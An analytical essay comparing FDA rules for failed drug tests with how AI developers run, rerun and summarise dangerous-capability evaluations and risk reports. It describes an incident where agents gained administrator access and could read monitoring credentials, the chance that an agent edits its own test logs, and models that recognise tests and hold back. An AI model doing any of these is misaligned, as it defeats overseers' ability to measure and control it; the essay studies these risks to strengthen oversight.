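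Where a developer stores the log also matters because, unlike a tablet in a drug test, an AI agent with enough access could edit the record of its own test. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The log should therefore be kept on a separate system that neither the model nor the team running the test can alter, and that accepts new entries but no deletions. A developer could also give an outside body a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changed an old entry, the code would no longer match. The outside body could check this when it asked for a transcript, without having seen any before then.

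## Handling a failed test

A laboratory that keeps every result will eventually record a failure, and somebody must decide what it means. Suppose a plant's tablets are allowed to contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose, and the assay of a new batch gives 89.5%. Either the batch is weak or the laboratory made a mistake. The staff have good reason to hope for a mistake, because the company would lose only an afternoon to it, rather than the full value of the batch.

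### From the first result to a decision

US rules require an investigation of every out-of-specification result, which is any result outside the acceptance criterion. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes the investigation, which starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the test solutions and tells a supervisor, who goes through the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, the calculations, the instrument and the reference solutions.

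The supervisor can use the leftover solutions to test a specific explanation. If the instrument may have malfunctioned briefly, the analyst can inject the same solution again. If the tablets may not have dissolved fully, the analyst can extract them for longer and see whether more drug comes out. An analyst who already knows of an error, such as a spilled solution, should write it down and stop the test. Finishing it would let the analyst see the result before deciding whether the spill mattered.

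If the supervisor finds clear evidence of an error that explains the 89.5%, the result is invalid and a retest replaces it. Without such evidence, the plant's quality unit takes over and examines the batch's production and sampling. It may order retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. The plant must set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure. Taking new tablets from the batch, known as resampling, is harder to justify because the plant needs evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch.

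If the investigation confirms the failure, the quality unit rejects the batch and checks others that the same fault may have affected. Often the investigation neither confirms the failure nor explains it. In the FDA's example of this, an assay gives 89.5% and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. If the production records and the batch's other tests show nothing unusual, the quality unit might reasonably release the batch.

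The 89.5% result stays in the record whatever the unit decides. A passing retest does not show that the earlier test was wrong. If neither test had a known fault, both are measurements of the same batch, and a laboratory that keeps only the pass is choosing evidence by its result. Records of old failures also reveal patterns. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare, so a laboratory that attributes failures to them every month has a problem with its training or equipment, even if each explanation is true.

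### United States v. Barr Laboratories

Many of these rules go back to *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in February 1993. Barr made generic drugs in New Jersey and New York, and FDA inspectors had criticised its handling of failed tests since 1989. Judge Alfred Wolin did not fully agree with either the government or Barr.

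The government argued that a batch fails if it has a single failing result, unless the company can invalidate that result. Wolin called this extreme because one bad result in a million would then fail the batch. But he also rejected Barr's procedure. When Barr's laboratory could not explain a failure, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. With a lower limit of 90%, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass.

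Wolin held that no fixed formula suits every failure, and that the number of retests should depend on the type of test and the product's history. But the company must stop retesting at a point it has set in advance. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome an unexplained failure, though seven out of eight possibly could. The FDA's later example also has seven passes and one failure.

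Wolin objected to averaging because a passing average can hide a failing result. He accepted that an average may estimate a batch's strength better than any single test, but he did not accept that a company could use an average to avoid explaining a failure. Averages are especially misleading when the test is meant to measure how much tablets differ. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 64.8% of the intended codeine. Barr tested 50 more, found nothing wrong and released the batch. The 50 good results show that most of the batch was probably fine, but they don't explain the weak tablet, and a patient could have taken another like it.

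Wolin ordered Barr to recall that batch and 11 of the 14 others the government had named. Barr kept the remaining three on the market, including one with several separate failures that it had investigated thoroughly and explained with evidence.

The FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and added the relevant parts to its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. The agency issued national guidance on failed tests in 2006. NSF's *Batch Testing, OOS Results & More* (2022) reports that the 2022 revision made mostly minor changes but greatly expanded the cautions about interpreting results. To show the problem with averaging, the FDA gives two sets of results that both average 90%. A failure at 89% followed by 90% and 91% tends to confirm that the batch is weak, but results of 80%, 85% and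 105% are too scattered to rely on.

A history in BioPharm International criticizes the ruling, arguing that the court and the FDA turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. This criticism has some merit, because a plant that runs thousands of tests a year will get some failures from good batches, and each one takes time to investigate. But the same history describes repeated testing until a sample passes as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

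### What repeated testing does to the odds

That abuse is known as testing into compliance. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a batch really contains 89% of the labelled dose, the limit is 90%, and the standard error of the test (the typical size of its random error) is one percentage point. The batch is then one standard error below the limit. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a single test will read high enough to pass the batch about 16% of the time. The chance of at least one pass in *n* tests is

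1 − 0.841^n

| Tests run | Bad batch passes if the laboratory reports only its best result | Bad batch passes if the laboratory uses the average of all results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% |

Running six tests therefore makes the decision much worse or much better, depending on how the laboratory uses the results. The right-hand column assumes that the sample is uniform and that the laboratory planned to average the results before it had the first one. The FDA allows averaging if the written method calls for it, though it wants plants to be cautious and treat a passing average as a failure when some of the individual assays failed.

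The figures also depend on the tests being independent, with a new random error in each. Real repeats share some of their errors. If an analyst uses the same faulty reference solution six times, all six results will be wrong in the same direction. If the tests share all their error, they pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one pass stays at 16% and averaging doesn't help.

By this arithmetic, Barr's rule of two passing retests added little leniency. A batch one standard error below the limit would have passed at most 18% of the time, barely more than with a single test. The larger problem was that Barr resampled when the retests also failed, which gave the batch more chances to pass. Eight of the 12 recalls were of batches Barr had released this way.

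### How laboratories make a failure disappear

A laboratory can keep a failed test from becoming official by using a trial injection. Before the official run, the analyst puts some of the batch's solution through the instrument under a file name such as "test", as if warming up the equipment. The analyst starts the official run if the result is good and prepares another sample if it is bad. The batch file then contains a single passing test, and an inspector has to search the instrument's audit trail or stray files to find the rest. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity explains why the agency cites firms for using real samples in such preparatory runs.

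Private notes can similarly hide results. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Warning Letter* summarises a 2025 case in which inspectors found discarded analytical records and unofficial personal diaries at Tentamus India, a testing company.

Other laboratories record the failure and then dismiss it without adequate evidence. Able Laboratories blamed an analyst's technique without evidence, and the practice continues. In *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025), FDA told a laboratory that it had accepted the same root cause in at least five investigations without enough scientific justification, and had relied on retests before looking properly for a source of contamination. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory*, which covers a letter of the same date, reports that the laboratory repeatedly gave the cause as "unknown laboratory error", which assumes the batch was fine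 without identifying any error.

A laboratory can also change the test. According to *FDA Warning Letter*, a trade report, one company had failing results from 22 lots that it suspected of cross-contamination. It modified its method and retested, and the lots failed again. It then switched to a new method it had never validated, got passing results and released the lots.

Sometimes the evidence is in the company's own paperwork. *Warning Letter of the Week* (Chemjobber, 2016) quotes an FDA letter to a Chinese maker of crude heparin, the raw material for a blood thinner. The FDA wrote that "you resampled until you obtained a passing result." The company's deviation form listed a series of results from the same batch, so the record showed the resampling but had not prevented it.

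When a laboratory omits results entirely, an inspector may still find them in someone else's files, where the laboratory can't easily remove them. Managers at a contract laboratory told the FDA that it had conducted only two investigations of failing results in two years. FDA's *Microbiological Testing Consulting LLC* (2026) explains that records from an inspection of one of its customers showed the laboratory had reported several other bad results in that time.

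FDA still finds such problems. Its *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026) cites 51 failing water tests that a Californian plant had not investigated adequately over about 14 months. When a test found too many microbes, the plant closed some of the affected valves until a retest passed but left other valves on the same system open. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) lists failure to investigate such results among the recurring issues in the year's letters to foreign manufacturers.

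### Six configurations and one reported score

An AI developer can test into compliance without altering any transcripts. Suppose its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its model would solve 55% in the long run. (These numbers are also invented.) Each test uses 100 tasks, so the standard error is about five points. The model is therefore one standard error above the danger threshold, just as the weak batch was one standard error below its limit.

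The developer tries six configurations, which differ in prompt wording or available tools, and reports the lowest score. If all six are equally effective and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one score falls below 50%, and the lowest score will average about 49%. A system card that reports only this score would contain a real test result but lead readers to the wrong conclusion about the model.

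Independence is harder to assume here than in the laboratory. If every configuration faces the same 100 tasks, they share any luck in the choice of tasks, which lowers the chance of a false pass. But the configurations may also differ in how well they bring out the model's abilities. One with a poor prompt and no tools might score 30% every time, and a developer who includes it can be nearly certain of a pass. The 65% is therefore an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

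A developer can also lower a score by how it counts unfinished runs. If a model answers 80 of 100 tasks and solves 48, its score is 48% if the blanks count as failures and 60% if they are excluded. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, recommends reporting the rate of empty responses and separating explicit refusals from requests that were silently dropped. Otherwise a developer could lower the score by adding a filter in front of the model, without making the model any less capable.

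### Twenty-seven private variants

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from tests of ability. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google tested ten over the three months the researchers sampled, and academic laboratories tested none.

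The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could affect its ranking. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped heavily, so the gap may well have been chance. A developer who could withdraw the lower score would still have gained four places. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model that had looked similarly good in internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

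With 27 identical models and a standard error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues could not see their private scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company gained. Many of the researchers disclosed that they also worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing because it requires no assumption about anyone's motives. Among other changes, Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

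There is much less evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. Little is known about how often developers rerun these tests and leave out some of the results, and outsiders could hardly measure this from the published scores alone.

### When a low score is the good result

A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard because customers buy capable models. On a dangerous-capability evaluation it usually wants a low score, because a high one may delay the release or oblige it to add safeguards. Working to get the best performance out of a model therefore generally helps a developer's business when the test is a leaderboard and hurts its business when the test is for dangerous capabilities. A company that sells security tools may be an exception, since it may be happy to advertise its model's hacking skill.

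A developer can therefore get a misleadingly low score with one run rather than six if it makes little effort to elicit the model's abilities, giving it a plain prompt, no tools and a single attempt at each task. This works like a lenient retest but is harder to detect, because it leaves no discarded runs for an inspector to find. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a score published without its elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration." It cites Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which found that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

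Developers can also under-elicit without meaning to, because good elicitation takes time and skill, and a team with a low score and a release date has little reason to keep trying. In its framework, one developer promises to use fine-tuning (further training on the skill in question), better prompts and extra tools, and to match the resources that real attackers would have. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on this criterion, a high mark by the standards of their review, but noted that it did not specify those resources or how much computing power the fine-tuning would use. A simple check would be to compare the settings behind a developer's advertised coding scores with those in its cyberattack tests. If the model had ten attempts and a full set of tools for the coding scores but one attempt and no tools in the cyberattack tests, the developer should have to explain why.

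Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let *q₁* be the chance that one run brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and *q₀* the chance if the model's risk is acceptable. After *n* independent clean runs, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

In one of Kaur's examples, a strong test has a *q₁* of 90% and a *q₀* of 10%. A single clean run divides the odds of danger by nine, which lowers a 50% probability to 10%. Suppose instead that a weak test has a *q₁* of 20% and a *q₀* of 5%. A clean run would then lower the probability only from 50% to about 46%. The developer could truthfully write "no dangerous behaviour observed" after either test.

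Kaur also warns against judging a test by how often it draws out harmful output. A procedure that does so in 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones doesn't distinguish between them. Extra effort is useful only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

### When the model recognises the test

By Kaur's formula, 13 clean runs of the weak test would count for slightly more than one clean run of the strong test. But this holds only if the runs are independent, and they may not be independent at all if the model can tell it is being tested. A model that recognises the test and holds back may do so in all 13 runs for the same reason.

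Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dangerous model would recognize a particular test and behave well throughout. Such a model will produce a clean record at least 80% of the time, however many runs the developer does. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was dangerous could therefore never get below about 44% on the basis of that test. Kaur uses information theory to make the general point that if one decision by the model determines how it behaves in every run, all the runs together can reveal no more than that decision does.

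Kaur's argument is theoretical and does not establish how often models do this, but it explains why even complete records can't make such a result valid. Transcripts may help if the model writes that it suspects a test. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it suspected nothing, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Fixing the problem requires better tests, and Kaur considers it an open question how much elicitation that adapts to the model can help.

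### Count every run

AI developers have good reasons to rerun evaluations, which are complicated software and sometimes break. A server crashes halfway through, a tool returns an error on every call, or the grading program marks correct answers as wrong. The resulting score is not a valid measurement of the model. Developers also need to try several configurations to find the strongest elicitation, so a rule that allowed only one run would make dangerous-capability evaluations worse.

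These points are right, but they don't require leaving a run out of the report. The minimal rule is that the developer counts and reports every run. For the invented test above, the report might state that the developer started six configurations of 100 tasks each, that 12 tasks did not finish because a server failed, and that the scores were 61%, 57%, 56%, 55%, 52% and 48%. A reader would see that the 48% was the exception. The developer could still argue that it was the best measurement, but readers could compare it with the other five scores.

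Reporting all six scores also avoids a dispute over which one should count. An attacker will look for the configuration that works best, which favours using the highest score, but the highest of six is partly luck, as on the leaderboard. The developer can settle this by running the best configuration again on new tasks and reporting that score as well.

The rule needs a strict definition of a run, or staff will carry out the equivalent of trial injections and call them pilot tests. A run should count as soon as the model receives a task from the evaluation, whatever the staff call it. Early versions of the model should have their own entries. The report also has to copy each run's settings from the test log, including any fine-tuning, because a complete list of weak runs is still weak evidence.

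Barr eventually had to accept something similar in a consent order, Pink Sheet reports. For two years after the FDA approved the validation of each suspended product that Barr brought back to market, the company had to tell the agency about every out-of-specification result on that product, unless it could clearly document the result as laboratory error. An inconclusive investigation did not qualify for the exception. Barr had to report within three working days of finding the cause or 30 days of the first result, whichever came sooner, so it could not avoid reporting a failure by leaving the investigation open.

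## Writing and signing the report

Most people who rely on a test, such as customers, journalists and heads of department, read a summary and never see the records. The summary's writer can mislead them without changing any results, by leaving out how many runs there were or which result failed.

### What a summary has to contain

The FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation calls for a report that summarises the manufacturer's data, discusses every deviation and unexpected result, describes any corrections and states clearly whether the process is under control. If it isn't, the report has to set out what must happen before the company can say that it is. The conclusion needs a documented justification and approval from the quality unit and the other responsible departments.

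The part about deviations is the easiest to satisfy badly. In the assay validation described earlier, one recovery came out at 91%. Suppose the pump really had failed. An analyst could write this up in either of two ways (both invented):

> A minor deviation occurred on day 2. After corrective action, all results met the acceptance criteria.

> Eight of nine recoveries were between 98% and 102%. The ninth was 91%. The pump log shows a pressure drop during that injection, and a second injection of the same solution gave 99.4%. Deviation report 3 explains why the 91% result is invalid.

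Both versions are true, but only the second includes what failed, by how much, and why the failure did not count. With those details, a reader can check the pump log and disagree.

The conclusion also has to stay within the evidence. Recoveries at 80, 100 and 120 mg support using the method for tablets of about that strength, but not for finding traces of the drug left in a cleaned mixing tank, where the amounts are thousands of times smaller. Calling the method "validated" without saying for what may lead someone to use it on the tank.

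### What the signature is for

Under US rules, the quality unit must approve or reject every procedure that affects quality, review the production records before releasing a batch, and make sure someone has investigated any errors. Its signature on a validation report therefore means that someone who did not do the work, and does not answer to production, has checked it. The signature also gives an inspector a named person to question.

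Signatures can lose this meaning in ordinary ways. A reviewer might receive 300 pages on a Friday afternoon while a truck waits for the batch. Another might see the summary but not the instrument files, which is roughly how Able Laboratories released batches with failing results still on its computers. Or several people might sign, each relying on the others. If five people read a report independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a particular mistake, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If four of them sign because the first one has, the chance is only 50%, but the signature page looks the same. Adding more signature lines may make review worse, because each signer has more reason to assume that somebody else has read the file.

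FDA inspectors can cite a firm when its quality unit's responsibilities and procedures are not in writing or not fully followed. For years this has been among the most common citations in the agency's annual counts of drug inspection findings. That is consistent with quality units existing mainly on paper, but the citation is broad. It covers firms with no written procedure as well as firms that ignore a good one, and inspectors can add it to almost any lapse the quality unit should have caught. The counts therefore don't measure how often quality units signed records without properly reviewing them.

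A better sign of careful review is whether the signer ever refuses. A quality unit that has approved 400 reports in a row might work at an excellent plant, or it might not be reading them. Rejected drafts with the reviewer's comments would help an inspector tell which, so a plant that throws them away loses its best evidence that its reviewers read the reports.

### Procedures written by an AI agent

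On April 2, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab after inspecting its plant in Livonia, Michigan, the previous October. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, the company made homeopathic drug products and had told investigators that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. A plant copies the instructions for each batch from the master production record, so a mistake in it can affect every batch. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the company's quality unit had not reviewed or verified what the agents wrote.

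Purolea had also shipped its products without validating the process that made them. When investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent, in the FDA's words, "never told you it was required" (quoted by the consultancy Exponent, 2026).

The agent may not have caused much of this. A company that learns the law by asking software would probably have had gaps in its files anyway, and plenty of firms failed to validate their processes before these tools existed. The FDA did not object to AI drafting itself. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites an attorney who made this point, and *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (BioPharm International, 2026) concludes that AI can help with drafting if the document then goes through the plant's normal quality controls.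 Purolea has since stopped making drugs, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*.

The case does illustrate the difference between an error and an omission. A careful reviewer may notice a wrong temperature in a fluent procedure. The missing validation did not appear anywhere in Purolea's documents, so a reviewer could have read every line and approved them all. Exponent also warns that omissions are harder to find than invented statements. To find one, a reviewer must check the document, item by item, against a list of legal requirements that comes from a source other than the document's author.

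### When text costs nothing

A thick, well-organised report used to be weak evidence that someone had done the work, because writing it took weeks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones produce such a report. A reader who sees one should then triple the odds that the company is careful. If careless companies can generate the same report in an afternoon, and 90% of them do, its length and polish tell the reader nothing about whether the company is careful, even if nobody lies.

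Details in a report are still useful as evidence if a reader can check them against something the writer doesn't control. A language model can easily invent a solvent's lot number, but it can't add a matching sale to the supplier's books. An inspector can ask for the supplier's invoice. This kind of checking doesn't help the public much, because readers of an AI developer's system card can't open the transcripts behind it.

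AI also reduces the work of reading long reports. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. The blogger thezvi, who reviewed it at length, was at first reassured that an outside tester had found no flaws in Anthropic's monitoring worse than those the company already knew about. During editing, a Claude model pointed out that the known flaws might themselves be bad, which made the finding less reassuring. But AI can only help readers examine what the developer chose to include in the report.

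### Late, missing and thin system cards

A system card that appears after people have started using a model can't inform their decision to use it. It is like a validation report written after the drug batch has shipped. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the model's first card about three weeks later, which didn't mention the company's safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

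The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of AI developers by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised their questions and added companies that had not taken part before. The index mostly measures whether a company discloses information such as its training data or computing power, not whether its test results justify its safety claims. IBM's high score is therefore very little evidence of how well it would have handled a dangerous result.

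Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so a six-week delay like Grok 4's would now be a violation. The EU code sets the same deadline for sending the Model Report to the AI Office. Both rules set a deadline but let the developer judge whether its evidence is good enough.

Release dates are also becoming a worse guide to when a model starts to matter. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was internally using Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than the best model it sold, and had no plans to release it. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through all of the company's pre-release tests. A document published only with a product launch would not cover such a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR later studied the pace of research at Anthropic,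 one of the most useful facts it received was the date each model became available to most of the company's employees.

### The February report and its correction

Anthropic's risk reports are meant to fill this gap. In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic explained that it would assess the company as a whole, including models that only its staff used, and would cover safeguards as well as capabilities. It planned a new report every three to six months. It rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

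| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research in key fields | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings are not defined numerically. As thezvi observes, the later report seems to have no strict definition of where "very low" ends and "low" begins. A drug plant's acceptance criterion prevents this ambiguity.

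METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". One answer would not have changed much, but a quality reviewer should catch such a mistake by comparing the count in the summary with the forms. More seriously, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

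METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but by then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Even if the conclusion was right, the report didn't establish it, so a quality unit that followed the 2011 guidance would still have sent the report back. Anthropic planned to revise the public version in response to METR's review, but the review came out in May, about three months after the report.

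The February report also had a more serious omission, which took longer to come to light. It did not cover the contractor platforms, where the biological-weapons filters had been off. METR could hardly have found this by reviewing the section on automated research. Readers of the chapters on weapons could also have missed it, because those chapters described classifiers, access controls and bug bounties in detail. In August, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its earlier judgement and said that the February risk had been "low" rather than "very low".

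### The August report and its reviewer

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, according to The Next Web.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the report's own argument. Anthropic divided the misalignment risk into parts and defended a claim about each. thezvi points out that one of these claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If one part of the risk is low, the total can't be very low. Anthropic set this part aside to concentrate on misalignment that arises by accident. That is a reasonable way to organise a chapter, but the total should still include the part set aside. thezvi accepts many of the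 individual claims as probably true, but expected stronger arguments and came away slightly less confident that the risk was low.

Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, check whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, and published the result. The model had access to the company's internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review first noted the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful.

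The review also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, and Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

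Twenty-four minutes is a short time to review a section of more than 60 pages. But this review passes the test that Purolea's documents failed, because its criticisms refer to particular events in the company's files. Access probably mattered more than the time spent. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the same section for METR using only the internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A reviewer who has only the report can find a weak argument but has no independent way to find an incident that the report leaves out.

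Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the section without doing so. A drug plant's quality unit would normally have the author address an accepted criticism before anyone signed the report, and would hold the batch until then. Anthropic has no reviewer with that power over its risk reports. The closest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and can request an external review of a risk report, but had not requested one.

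### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company had also listed safeguards that it planned to finish by the time it met the threshold, including much stronger security and central logging. A statement about whether research had doubled in speed therefore also indicated whether those safeguards were due.

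In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

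Drug laboratories have a rule for results this close to a limit. The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for drug tests, tells them to round a result to the same number of decimal places as the limit before comparing the two. If the limit were 2, a chemist would record 1.97 as 2. The analogy with Anthropic is imperfect, because 1.97 came from only one indicator and Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. But Anthropic had no rounding rule, so whoever wrote the sentence could choose how to describe a near miss.

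The public sentence also left out information that the private one contained. If the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but someone who read only "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the chance was substantial.

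The wording went on changing over the next three months, depending partly on the reader.

| When | For whom | What Anthropic wrote about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | The public | Research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August 2026 | METR and others with the private report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| Early November 2026 | Investors, in a securities filing that Cotra quotes | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
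| November 10, 2026 | The public | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

Some of this may reflect real progress, because the August report covered the period up to July 15 and Anthropic's models improved afterwards. Only the first two rows refer to the same point in time.

Anthropic defends its private versions by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argued that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said in response to METR's broader study that many of its conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research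 but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish is right about the uncertainty. Most of the METR team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other plausible assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, nobody could have shown in August that Anthropic was past the threshold.

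But this uncertainty is a reason to publish the qualification. Confidentiality doesn't explain the omission either. Competitors already knew from the public sentence that the speed-up was significant and below two. Adding "though it may be more" would have revealed no training method or computing power figure. Readers would have learned that the company was unsure whether it had reached its own warning line, which is the main thing they needed from that section.

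### Unwelcome disclosures or a favourable summary

These reports can be read as a success for documentation. Anthropic told the public that filters had been off for eleven months, that an earlier rating was wrong, and that its reviewer found part of the report too reassuring. It also described the limits of its monitoring of internal use. Staff read about 50 of the most concerning transcripts a week, and in two of the company's tests, a filter meant to remove false alarms also discarded most of the real ones. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, concluded that Anthropic was revealing much more than it had to, and found the report moderately good news overall, provided the company was not leaving out the worst.

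The other reading is that the company wrote a favourable summary with some embarrassing facts in it. The missing survey answer, the omitted contractor platforms and the lost qualification about research speed all made the risk look smaller. If each mistake had been equally likely to understate or overstate the risk, all three would understate it one time in eight. That is weak evidence of bias, and it is weaker still because critics look harder for mistakes that understate risk. Anthropic also set the misalignment rating higher than it thought its arguments required, which is evidence against this reading.

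Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different sentences. Anthropic was most forthcoming about events such as the filter failure, where it gave counts that someone with access could check. It was least reliable when it condensed uncertain evidence into a judgement that affected its own obligations. An executive who wants to be honest can still find "not yet" a fair description of 1.97, especially when the alternative is to announce that several unfinished safeguards are due. A quality unit exists to have that sentence reviewed by someone who doesn't face the consequences of changing it.

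It is also unclear how much a legal duty contributed to these disclosures. Anthropic wrote in February that the risk report implemented its own policy, and that it might serve some regulatory requirements but was not designed to cover them all. Separate documents would deal with the rest. Most of the unwelcome disclosures therefore came from a voluntary policy that the company could withdraw. Writing the reports may not have uncovered the filter failure, which Anthropic missed in February. But the second report did give Anthropic a regular occasion to correct the first in public. A system card would not have done so, because developers write each one for a new model and seldom return to the old ones.

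A simple check could close much of the gap between the public and private versions. Someone who has read both, and who does not report to the authors, could certify without revealing secrets that no public conclusion is more confident than its private counterpart. Claude's review of the misalignment section came close to this, but Claude belongs to the company and could not hold up publication.

### What other developers publish

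METR could catch Anthropic's "not yet" only because Anthropic had shown it the private version, so the lack of similar findings about other developers is not evidence that their summaries are more faithful.

OpenAI publishes system cards for its main models, a framework for catastrophic risks and, since the Hugging Face incident, a long account of what its staff missed. Google publishes model cards and, for its most capable Gemini models, separate reports on how they performed against its safety framework. xAI publishes model cards and a framework, which it revised four times without explaining the changes. When the August risk report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. It seems more likely that rivals had not looked as hard or had not told anyone than that they had fewer failures.

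The companies differ less in what they have shown to outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. If METR compared this private evidence with each company's public statements, readers could learn whether Anthropic's summaries are unusually favourable or just unusually easy to check.

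## Inspecting the records and penalising bad ones

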